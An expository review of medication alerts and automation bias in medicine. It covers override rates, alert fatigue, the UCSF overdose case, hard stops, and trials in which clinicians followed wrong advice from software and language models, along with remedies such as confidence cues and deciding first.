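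An override rate does not show how many overrides were appropriate, meaning that the alert did not apply to the patient or the clinician had a good reason to proceed. PSNet, the patient safety website of a US government agency, summarises a study of nearly 340,000 overrides at one hospital over three years. Reviewers judged 98% of overrides appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 26.4% for alerts about a patient's age and 2.2% for alerts about poor kidney function. A doctor who learned from duplicate-drug alerts that overrides are nearly always appropriate would be wrong about almost every kidney alert. The hospital used an older in-house system, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

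Some inappropriate overrides have killed or injured patients. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a woman who moved to a rehabilitation centre with a wrong dose of digoxin, a heart drug. The centre's order was for 625 micrograms a day, ten times the correct dose. The pharmacist saw a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum and overrode it without calling the doctor, although the centre's policy required a call. The patient received the dose and died.

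Another case, on PSNet, began with a default like the one for methotrexate. The order form for phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, was prefilled with "three times a day". A busy resident left it unchanged and overrode the dose alert. The patient went home on 500 mg three times a day and had temporary symptoms of poisoning. The hospital then changed the default to once daily, so that preventing this error no longer depends on a resident reading the alert.

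Larger studies also link overrides to harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* cites one that found 22 serious adverse drug events in three months among overrides of interaction alerts. Estimating the risk of an override would also require the total number of overrides and the number of similar events among patients whose doctors had good reason to proceed. An appropriate override can also prevent harm, as one would have for Stone's patient.

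### Alert fatigue

Most alerts do not matter, for the base-rate reason given earlier. Clinicians correctly ignore these, but then also ignore the few that do matter, a pattern called alert fatigue. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) cites a study in which primary care clinicians in the US veterans' health system received more than 100 alerts a day.

Each new type of alert makes the existing ones less effective, even if the new alerts are sometimes right. Suppose doctors see 1,000 alerts a month, 50 of which matter, and they act on 40% of those 50, or 20. The hospital then switches off a type that produces 600 alerts, of which 2 matter. Doctors now need to act on only 42% of the remaining 48 to reach 20 again. If seeing fewer alerts raises the share to 60%, they act on 29.

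This calculation assumes that doctors pay more attention when there are fewer alerts. Nobody has established how many irrelevant alerts a doctor can tolerate, according to *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*, so a hospital cannot calculate the right number in advance. The hospital also has to accept that two patients a month will get no warning, which makes removal difficult to defend afterwards. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011) argue in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* that software companies may resist cutting alerts because they fear lawsuits.

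### The 38½ tablets at UCSF

Alert fatigue contributed to an overdose at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), in 2013. A 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was in its children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that he was supposed to take a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening, but he took 38½ tablets.

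Salber's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* retells the case from a book by Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF. A pharmacist had asked the resident to correct her original order to a dose of 160 mg. The order form automatically used the unit from the previous entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so when the resident typed 160, meaning the total dose, the form recorded 160 mg/kg. One tablet contains 160 mg of the ingredient doctors use to calculate the dose, so the order came to one tablet per kilogram. The boy must have weighed about 38.5 kg.

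The resident could still have caught the mistake when the software warned her about the dose. But colleagues had told her to "just ignore the alerts", advice that PSNet considers a major cause of the overdose. The number on the screen also matched the one the pharmacist had requested, and only the unit was wrong.

The order then went to a robot instead of a pharmacist. A person counting out 38½ tablets for one dose might have stopped to ask why, but the robot supplied what the order specified.

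The nurse who received the tablets was filling in on an unfamiliar ward and thought the dose seemed large, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), which rounds the number of tablets up to 39. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but instead scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the screen confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. The boy had no reason to object, because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

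He later felt anxious, confused and numb all over, then had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived.

Everyone involved had a reason to trust the previous step. The form's designers assumed that a doctor correcting an order would want the same unit. The robot's task made sense only if people had already checked the dose. The nurse treated the scan as an independent check of the dose, but a barcode scan only compares the tablets with the order, which was wrong.

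The number of checks therefore made the process look safer than it was. Suppose that a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each miss 1 wrong dose in 10. If they judge the dose independently, 1 wrong dose in 1,000 gets past all three. If a robot replaces the pharmacist's judgment and a scanner replaces the nurse's, neither machine catches errors in the order itself, so 1 wrong dose in 10 reaches the patient. The robot and the scanner still help prevent other errors, such as giving a patient the wrong tablet.

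A hard stop on any dose more than ten times the usual one would have caught this order. It would also have blocked high-dose methotrexate for a cancer patient, unless someone had written a separate limit for cancer treatment.

### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Septra (trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole) is also dangerous in combination with warfarin. It slows the breakdown of warfarin, so a patient who takes both may bleed severely. In 2010 Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial comparing standard practice with a "nearly hard stop" meant to keep doctors from ordering the two drugs together. Bell and colleagues count the trial among those in which alerts improved prescribing.

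The researchers nevertheless ended the trial early because the alert had caused clinically important delays for four patients who needed immediate treatment. The alert could delay the antibiotic when a patient needed it, or lead a doctor to stop warfarin by mistake, which raises the patient's risk of a blood clot. That mistake was possible because the combination of drugs triggered the alert, so a doctor could clear it by removing either one. Bell and colleagues note that the delays did not lead to a recorded bad outcome, but they showed a risk that a count of avoided prescriptions would have missed.

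The hard stop is itself a default rule, and it can be written in the same form as the rule for penicillin:

OrdersBothDrugs(x) : ¬NeedsBothNow(x) / Block(x)

The rule's prerequisite is an order that would combine warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and its justification is that the patient does not urgently need both. Unless the record has a field for urgent need, the software has nothing that contradicts the justification, so it blocks the order even when the patient does urgently need both drugs. An example would be a patient who takes warfarin because of a mechanical heart valve and develops *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection for which trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the standard treatment.

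Whether to block depends on how common such patients are. Let p be their share among the blocked orders, b the probability that blocking spares an ordinary patient serious harm, and h the probability that the delay seriously harms an exception. Blocking does more good than harm if

(1 − p)·b > p·h.

If a drug combination would harm 1% of ordinary patients, and blocking it would harm 20% of the patients who are exceptions, a hard stop protects more patients than it harms only while exceptions make up less than about 4.8% of the blocked orders, or 1 in 21. If the combination is almost always fatal, the hard stop remains worthwhile with far more exceptions.

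A hospital can lower h by letting doctors quickly override the hard stop in an emergency. But if the override takes only a few seconds, doctors in a hurry will use it for other patients too, and the hard stop becomes an ordinary alert again. Reviewing these overrides later would at least reveal this.

### Better prescribing and healthier patients

The trial of the nearly hard stop is one of 69 studies in the review by Bell and colleagues. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of the studies (84%), but the share was lower among the randomised trials (8 of 13, or 62%) than among the other studies (50 of 56, or 89%). Most of those 56 compared prescribing before and after an alert went live, and only 12 accounted for seasonal changes. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore have had causes other than the alerts.

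The results also varied by type of alert. For 43 studies, the reviewers could tell which type had produced the result.

| Type of alert | Studies in which prescribing improved |
|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 4 of 4 |
| Hospital's list of preferred drugs | 8 of 9 |
| Dose outside the usual range | 6 of 7 |
| Laboratory result that affects the drug | 9 of 11 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 5 of 10 |
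| Disease that affects the choice of drug | 4 of 8 |

The two weakest types, interactions and diseases, are also two of the main ways a patient can be an exception. Whether an interaction matters often depends on the dose, the length of treatment and the alternatives, so a simple rule produces many irrelevant alerts. However, the table counts large and small improvements equally, and some rows contain only a few studies.

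Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients. Seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage, and two found no significant difference. The other two were the trial of the nearly hard stop and a Greek study of an alert meant to keep heart surgeons from continuing antibiotics too long when using them to prevent infection. The alert improved prescribing by that standard, but surgical infections rose afterwards. The researchers considered the rate still acceptable.

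That study had no randomised comparison group, so the infections may have risen for another reason. The shorter course may also have been right for most patients but too short for a few whom the alert did not identify. A hospital that measured only the length of treatment would have counted the alert as a success and missed the rise in infections.

*Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* (Colin, Octaviany and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for alerts. Decision support lowered the risk of medication errors by 20%, but alerts lowered it by only 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure for alerts comes from a single trial, while the decision support group includes very different tools, such as insulin dose calculators. The result is therefore weak evidence against alerts in general, but it fits the phenytoin case,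 in which changing the order form worked more reliably than the warning.

### Tiers, filters, quiet displays and a second person

Hospitals can make alerts less tiring without removing them all. One way is tiering, which reserves interruptions for the most serious dangers. PSNet recommends tiering, but direct evidence is limited. *User Perspectives on Barriers and Facilitators* reports interviews at psychiatric hospitals, where pharmacists had tiered alerts and still complained of fatigue. They had to give a reason for overriding serious alerts and only had to read minor ones, yet one pharmacist described colleagues clicking "bypass, bypass, bypass". The interviews do not show whether the fatigue would have been worse without tiers, but they suggest that tiers help little if too many alerts remain in the top tier.

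Context filters, which use facts about the patient to decide whether an alert is relevant, have stronger support. In a randomised Dutch trial that Bakker and colleagues published in 2024, alerts tailored to intensive care reduced the use of dangerous drug combinations. Bell and colleagues add that patients also spent less time in intensive care. Randomised trials that show a benefit to patients are rare in this field. But an earlier randomised trial by Duke and colleagues, which added context to interaction alerts for high-risk patients, found no significant effect on prescribing. Adding facts to an alert may do little for doctors who have stopped reading alerts, while removing irrelevant alerts gives them less reason to stop reading.

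A filter can also hide an exception. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examines a filter that uses recorded evidence that a patient has tolerated a drug. Such a filter makes sense for someone who has a penicillin allergy on record from childhood and has since taken penicillin without trouble. But if the software inferred tolerance from a prescription the patient never took, it would suppress a correct warning.

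Machine learning can make alerts more selective. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes MedAware, a commercial system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It generated almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's rule-based system, and the alerts were 5 times as relevant and led to over 8 times as many prescribing changes. If the last figure is per alert, as the relevance figure seems to be, MedAware led to only about 8 changes for every 100 that the older system prompted. Some of the changes that MedAware did not prompt may have been unnecessary, but some may have prevented harm.

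At two Boston hospitals, the existing software would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, so the two kinds of system detect partly different problems. Reviewers considered 79.7% of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid. A hospital that replaced its rules with a system like MedAware would gain some warnings and lose others, and would need to check whether the lost warnings covered rare but deadly combinations.

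A passive alert appears on the screen without requiring a response. All four studies of passive alerts in the review by Bell and colleagues found better prescribing. In one, on adjusting doses to kidney function, patients also had less kidney damage. None of the four studies was randomised, so they do not show that passive alerts work better than interruptions. Passive alerts are a reasonable choice for advice that can wait, but a poor one for warning of a fatal dose, because a busy doctor may not look at that part of the screen.

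The evidence is thinnest for second-person approval. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines a milder measure, requiring a password, at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. A password slows an override, but the same doctor can enter it without asking anyone. A rule that involves a second person can also fail, as in the digoxin case, where the pharmacist was supposed to call the prescriber but did not, and the software let the order through anyway.

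Requiring real approval would have held the digoxin order until the two had spoken. It would also have made a patient with an urgent need wait for the call, as happened in the trial of the nearly hard stop. The approver must also judge the dose independently. At UCSF, a second person who saw "160" and remembered asking for 160 mg might have approved the order.

### Learning from override reasons

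Doctors who override an alert sometimes know something the rule does not account for. In the kidney disease study, they had to select a reason for overriding.

| Reason for overriding | Number | Share of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 38% |
| Will review the chart | 188 | 25% |
| Will discuss with the patient | 179 | 24% |
| Will order a different dose | 11 | 1% |
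| Other | 81 | 11% |

The first three reasons account for 88% of the overrides, but they all postpone the decision and do not show whether the patient was an exception. The 98 comments that doctors typed are more useful because many include a specific fact.

One doctor wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that an ACE inhibitor had caused a dangerous swelling, often of the face or throat. The software already had a rule that suggests losartan for such patients, so this was probably an unrecorded exception: the doctor knew about the reaction, but it wasn't in the field that the rule checked. Entering it there would let the software use it for the next doctor.

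Other comments mention high potassium levels, which ACE inhibitors and ARBs can both make worse. If the alert's rules did not check potassium, these patients were unencoded exceptions, and the developers could add the latest potassium result to the filter. The same applies to patients whose blood pressure was high only at the clinic. One doctor wrote that a patient's home readings were excellent, but the filter used clinic readings.

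Unknown exceptions are harder to find this way because a doctor can only type what someone has noticed. Similar comments from several doctors about an unexpected reaction could still be an early clue to one.

Doctors' comments are not always correct. A doctor who types "does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease) may have spotted a laboratory error or may have missed the diagnosis. Someone has to check the comment against the patient's record before changing the rule, since a filter based on a mistaken comment would turn off the alert for patients who need it. Postponed alerts are even less informative because doctors could choose "remind me next visit" without giving a reason. In 18 of the 182 cases, they postponed the same alert again.

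The orders also show that an override rate can understate an alert's effect. Doctors accepted the suggested blood test in 28.2% of the alerts and signed only 32.5% of those orders, so about 9% of the alerts led directly to a test. Yet in the full trial, patients whose doctors saw the alert had a larger drop in blood pressure, and 49.9% of them received treatment in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% of the others. Many doctors apparently closed the alert and acted on it later.

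Pre-selected orders also created a new kind of error. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake. One patient noticed losartan on a visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it. The doctor replied that it might have been a misunderstanding and removed the drug. A review of overrides alone would have missed this case, because the doctor had accepted the alert.

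Hospitals can use such findings to improve their rules. In a study summarised by PSNet, researchers used an algorithm to look for antibiotic overdoses and found that many had reached patients and caused symptoms. They used the data to refine the alerts and remove some useless ones. But collecting reasons doesn't help until someone acts on them, as with the complaints about carvedilol described earlier.

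## Automation bias: evidence from clinicians

Clinicians override most alerts, but they also accept some advice they should reject, as Stone's resident and the nurse at UCSF did. When software treats an unusual patient as a typical one, the clinician is often the last person who can catch the error, and automation bias makes them less likely to do so.

Over-reliance leads to two kinds of error. Stone's resident made a commission error by following wrong advice. A doctor who fails to order a thyroid test for a patient on amiodarone because the broken alert did not fire makes an omission error. Omission errors are hard to count outside an experiment because they leave nothing in the record, whereas a commission error leaves an order that matches the advice.

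### Why checking lapses

Suppose that checking a recommendation takes two minutes and always reveals whether it is wrong. If 1 recommendation in 10 is wrong, a doctor who checks them all spends 20 minutes, on average, for each error found. If 1 in 1,000 is wrong, finding each error takes more than 33 hours. At that lower error rate, a doctor who follows 200 recommendations without checking has an 82% chance of meeting no wrong ones. The doctor therefore learns from experience that checking is a waste of time, and may have stopped doing it by the time a wrong recommendation appears.

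Making the software more accurate does not solve this. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which people who monitored a highly reliable system were worse at noticing its failures. A more accurate system can still be safer overall. If software is wrong for 10 patients in 1,000 and doctors catch half of the errors, 5 errors reach patients. If it is wrong for 1 in 1,000 and doctors catch only a tenth of the errors, 0.9 reach patients on average. But when the more accurate software is wrong about a patient, the doctor is much less likely to catch the error.

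Saving effort doesn't fully explain automation bias. Lyell and colleagues describe experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed to spot an error and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users may consider the system's judgment better than their own, and that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias. Goddard and colleagues systematically reviewed the causes and possible remedies in 2012, but in 2017 Lyell and colleagues still thought it unclear which of the proposed causes were real, and under which circumstances.

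### Prescribing with false alarms and missing alerts

Goddard and colleagues also showed that general practitioners sometimes changed a correct prescription to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues then tested both kinds of error in a simulated prescribing system with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students prescribed a list of drugs for each of nine invented patients, and every list contained one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient.

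In three of the nine cases, the software gave no alerts and the students knew this. In another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous drug. In the last three, it missed the dangerous drug and gave a false alert about a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and had instructed them to always check alerts against the reference.

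| Share of cases in which the student | No alerts | Correct alert | False alarm and missing alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug that the patient needed (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Without the alert software, the students caught about half of the dangerous drugs. When the software was running but didn't flag the drug, they caught only 22%. They apparently took the lack of an alert as a sign that the drug was safe, and a broken alert can lead to the same mistake.

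Suppose these rates applied to 1,000 patients, each with one dangerous drug on their list, and the software gave a correct alert for all but one of them. Students without alerts would miss about 491 of the dangerous drugs, and students with alerts about 84. A hospital would be right to install the software. But for the one patient without a correct alert, the software would raise the chance that the student misses the drug from 49% to 78%.

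The students also overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of cases. Some gave reasons such as "patient usual dose", so they had trouble recognising when the software was right as well as when it was wrong.

Interruptions and longer drug lists made no clear difference to automation bias, possibly because the short, uninterrupted cases were already hard. Students without alerts missed almost half of the dangerous drugs in those cases too. The participants were 24 years old on average and had little prescribing experience, and no real patient depended on them. The experiment is good evidence that missing alerts and false alarms can mislead new prescribers, but it can't show how often such errors happen on a hospital ward.

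### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Experienced doctors can also be misled, though less easily. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had written, but the radiologists believed it came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

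| Readers' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the two columns is larger than the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column. The readers did not rate the images without suggestions, so the two effects cannot be separated. If, for example, inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of images correctly on their own, right suggestions added about 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away about 40.

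An eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. This drop is an omission error in specialists. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases on which the AI failed.

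In another experiment, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed clinicians predictions from a systematically biased model, and the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7%. Systematic errors resemble the problem of exceptions more closely than scattered errors do, because a default rule is also wrong for the same kind of patient every time.

Estimates can be much lower when researchers count only the errors that the software caused. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that AI improved performance overall and that automation bias "in its purest form" occurred in about 7% of cases. These were errors that participants would probably not have made without the software. Time pressure seemed to make these errors more severe but did not make them more frequent, though there may have been too few to detect a change in frequency.

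Wrong advice from people has a similar effect. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming either from AI or from a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount with either label.

### Wrong advice from language models

An LLM can give a wrong diagnosis in fluent, confident prose, and doctors may need special training to resist it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six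 recommendations.

Physicians who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some altered ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

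These averages cover all six cases and so combine right and wrong advice. If the whole adjusted difference came from the three altered cases, physicians given wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on those than physicians given good advice. The trial doesn't show how they would have scored with no advice, because it had no group that worked without ChatGPT. As Sánchez points out, it also had no group without the training, so the 20-hour course may have reduced automation bias in these doctors even though it did not eliminate it.

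Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) used a better comparison in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 difficult cases. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, while in the others it ran where the physician could not see it.

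The assistant helped overall. Physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see its suggestions and 62.3% when they could not. But when the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave that same wrong diagnosis as their first choice in 55.8% of cases if they could see it, compared with 38.8% if they could not.

Judging by the cases with hidden suggestions, physicians might have made most of the mistakes in the 55.8% without the AI, because the features that mislead an LLM can also mislead a doctor. The remaining 17 points could reflect chance in a study of this size or substantial harm from the AI. The paper's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the tool. The physicians without AI also had no access to the references they would normally use.

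### Do explanations reveal the errors?

Developers often propose explanations as a remedy, expecting that doctors who see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when they are bad. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, adding an explanation to the biased predictions raised accuracy only from 61.7% to 63.9%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The gain was not statistically significant.

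Explanations in ordinary language might do better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases. The ranges below cover answers with correct and incorrect explanations.

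| GPT-4's answer | GPT-4 was right | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

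Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors. It may have done so compared with the five-item list, but radiologists who saw a single diagnosis without reasoning agreed with wrong answers about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. Most of the advantage over a single diagnosis seems to come from the other cases, in which GPT-4 was right more often and radiologists were somewhat more willing to accept its answer.

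The evidence on wrong advice is also thin, because GPT-4's step-by-step answers were wrong in only four of the 20 cases. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which the three formats were all right or all wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

The result for the five-item list suggests that offering doctors several diagnoses may be less cautious than it seems, even though doctors use such lists in their own reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options may look complete, so that a doctor stops thinking about other diagnoses. Patients with unusual diseases are the most likely to have a diagnosis that is not on the list.

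An explanation can also make a doctor more willing to follow advice. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked the answer of one model, GPT-o3, first in 57.7% of the 265 cases where they preferred its reasoning, but in only 1 of the 50 where they rejected it. They still trusted some wrong answers and distrusted some right ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another study in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the suggested diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors.

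### Confidence ratings and withheld advice

Another remedy is to tell doctors how far to trust each recommendation. Doctors may already have some sense of this. In The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?*, researchers who compared advice labelled as AI with advice labelled as human report that physicians often relied on inaccurate advice but felt less confident about it. A visible warning might prompt them to check the advice they doubt.

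Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about the accuracy of an LLM's advice in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light signal for each recommendation. The rating averaged the judgments of three LLMs from different model families.

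Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. This is the most direct trial evidence that a remedy works against wrong LLM advice. However, the average again combines cases with right and wrong advice. If the cues helped only in the three altered cases, the gain there was about 15 points. If they also discouraged physicians from following good advice, the gain in the altered cases was larger, and losses in the other cases offset part of it in the average. The trial tested the two cues only together, so the benchmark figure may have added nothing to the effect of the traffic light.

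A traffic light would be much less informative in ordinary use. Suppose it turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, about 95% of red lights are justified, but if only 1 in 1,000 is wrong, fewer than 2% are. So many false red lights could cause alert fatigue in doctors. The light would also stay green for an exception that all the models misjudge in the same way.

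Software can instead withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding on treatment for acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions made them less accurate than when they worked alone, and increased both unnecessary and missed treatments. When the software withheld those predictions, the clinicians recovered part of the lost accuracy and made 55% of treatment decisions correctly. But they were still more likely to leave a patient who needed treatment untreated.

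Clinicians may have read the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The rise in missed treatments occurred only among those who had not used AI in their practice before. This gives some support for training clinicians in what an abstention means, although experienced users may differ from others in many other ways. The experiment was a best case, because it withheld exactly the inaccurate predictions. Real software would have to detect these itself, and the detectors described earlier often fail on patients who look ordinary.

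### Training, warnings and deciding first

Lyell and colleagues cite experiments that tried to reduce automation bias by exposing people to system failures, teaching them about the bias or prompting them to verify the system's output. They conclude that these measures had little success. Many of the experiments came from aviation and process control, so the results may not carry over to medicine. A general warning is probably too weak as well. Students in the prescribing experiment were given one and still left out a safe drug in 64% of the cases with a false alarm. The warning may have prevented some errors, but the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison.

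A more specific measure is to have doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the software's. This should protect a doctor who is right from wrong advice, or at least make any change of mind deliberate. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial that Everett and colleagues published in 2026, in which physicians received AI advice either before or after giving their own opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Deciding first is therefore a reasonable choice, but the trial evidence so far concerns average performance and does not show that doctors who decide first resist wrong advice better.

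Doctors who decide before seeing the software's advice may also benefit less from it when it is right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before doctors had formed a first impression, and did little if they came later. A doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it even when the software has correctly caught an exception that the doctor missed.

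The Nigerian health workers described earlier wrote a plan first and still changed many prescriptions after an LLM's feedback, so planning first does not necessarily make people unwilling to change their plans. These trials did not test whether planning first makes people better at choosing when to change their plans.

### When right advice outweighs wrong advice

Doctors can also trust software too little. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians evidently failed to use much of its correct reasoning. The trial did not measure why, but they may have held on to their own first impressions.

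Large trials in real clinics give the strongest evidence of benefit. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more frequent with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. If over-reliance had caused radiologists to miss many more cancers, this rate should have risen.

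*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a population-scale study in which older computer-aided detection software was linked to lower accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.871 compared with 0.919. The benefit therefore depends on the system and on how radiologists use it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they were without advice. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. A tenfold increase in odds would raise a doctor's accuracy from 50% to about 91%.

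Whether software helps on average depends on the size of both effects and on how often it is wrong. Let G be the number of errors that right advice prevents per patient, L the number that wrong advice adds, and w the share of patients who receive wrong advice. The software reduces errors overall if

(1 − w)·G > w·L, or w < G/(G + L).

In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts prevented 40.8 omission errors per 100 cases, more than the 28.7 that missing alerts added. When commission errors were also counted, correct alerts prevented 42.9 errors per 100 cases and wrong ones added 85.6. By that count, the software would reduce errors as long as it was wrong in fewer than a third of cases.

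That limit treats all errors as equally harmful. If each error caused by wrong advice did 100 times as much harm as each error prevented by right advice, the limit would fall to about 0.5%, or 1 case in 200. A system that is wrong for 1 patient in 1,000 would still be below the limit. This is a good argument for keeping such a system, but it doesn't justify leaving that one patient unprotected.

#### A chatbot that left no trace in doctors' notes

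One large trial found no sign that doctors had copied an LLM's conclusions. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Before the appointment, two thirds of the patients talked to PreA, a chatbot that took their history and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The specialist read the report just before seeing the patient. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own than for those who had not.

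To look for automation bias, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the specialists' notes on 576 chatbot patients from those on 300 other patients. The classifier did no better than chance, and the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes did not differ significantly between the two groups.

This is reassuring about wholesale copying in a busy hospital, which simulated studies cannot examine. But the researchers had deliberately made copying difficult by showing specialists the report only on the patient's phone. A specialist could still adopt a diagnosis from the report and type it in their usual style, and the classifier would probably not detect this. The diagnoses in the notes matched the chatbot's in 66.7% of cases and explicitly contradicted them in only a few per cent. Most of the remaining cases had no diagnosis to compare.

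High agreement is expected if both the chatbot and the specialist are right. To find over-reliance, the researchers would have needed to know which reports were wrong, and how often specialists who had not seen those reports made the same mistake. Cusacovich and colleagues had that comparison, but only with simulated patients. Also, if a specialist accepted a rare wrong diagnosis, it would have almost no effect on a comparison of several hundred notes.

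### Failures of one in a thousand

Researchers plant many errors because they would otherwise see too few. The 27 radiologists in the mammography experiment each read 40 test images, for a total of 1,080 readings. If 1 in 1,000 suggestions had been wrong, the experiment would have included about one wrong suggestion. The researchers would have needed about 100,000 readings to observe 100 wrong suggestions.

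Planting errors changes the behaviour that the experiment is meant to measure. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the mammography test images, and alerts were wrong in half of the prescribing cases that had them. An attentive participant could become suspicious within an hour. A doctor who has followed a thousand good recommendations has no such reason to be suspicious, so clinicians at work might catch fewer errors than participants do. But participants also know that nobody will be hurt. A doctor with a real patient may check more carefully, order another test or notice that the patient is getting worse. It isn't clear from the experiments which difference matters more.

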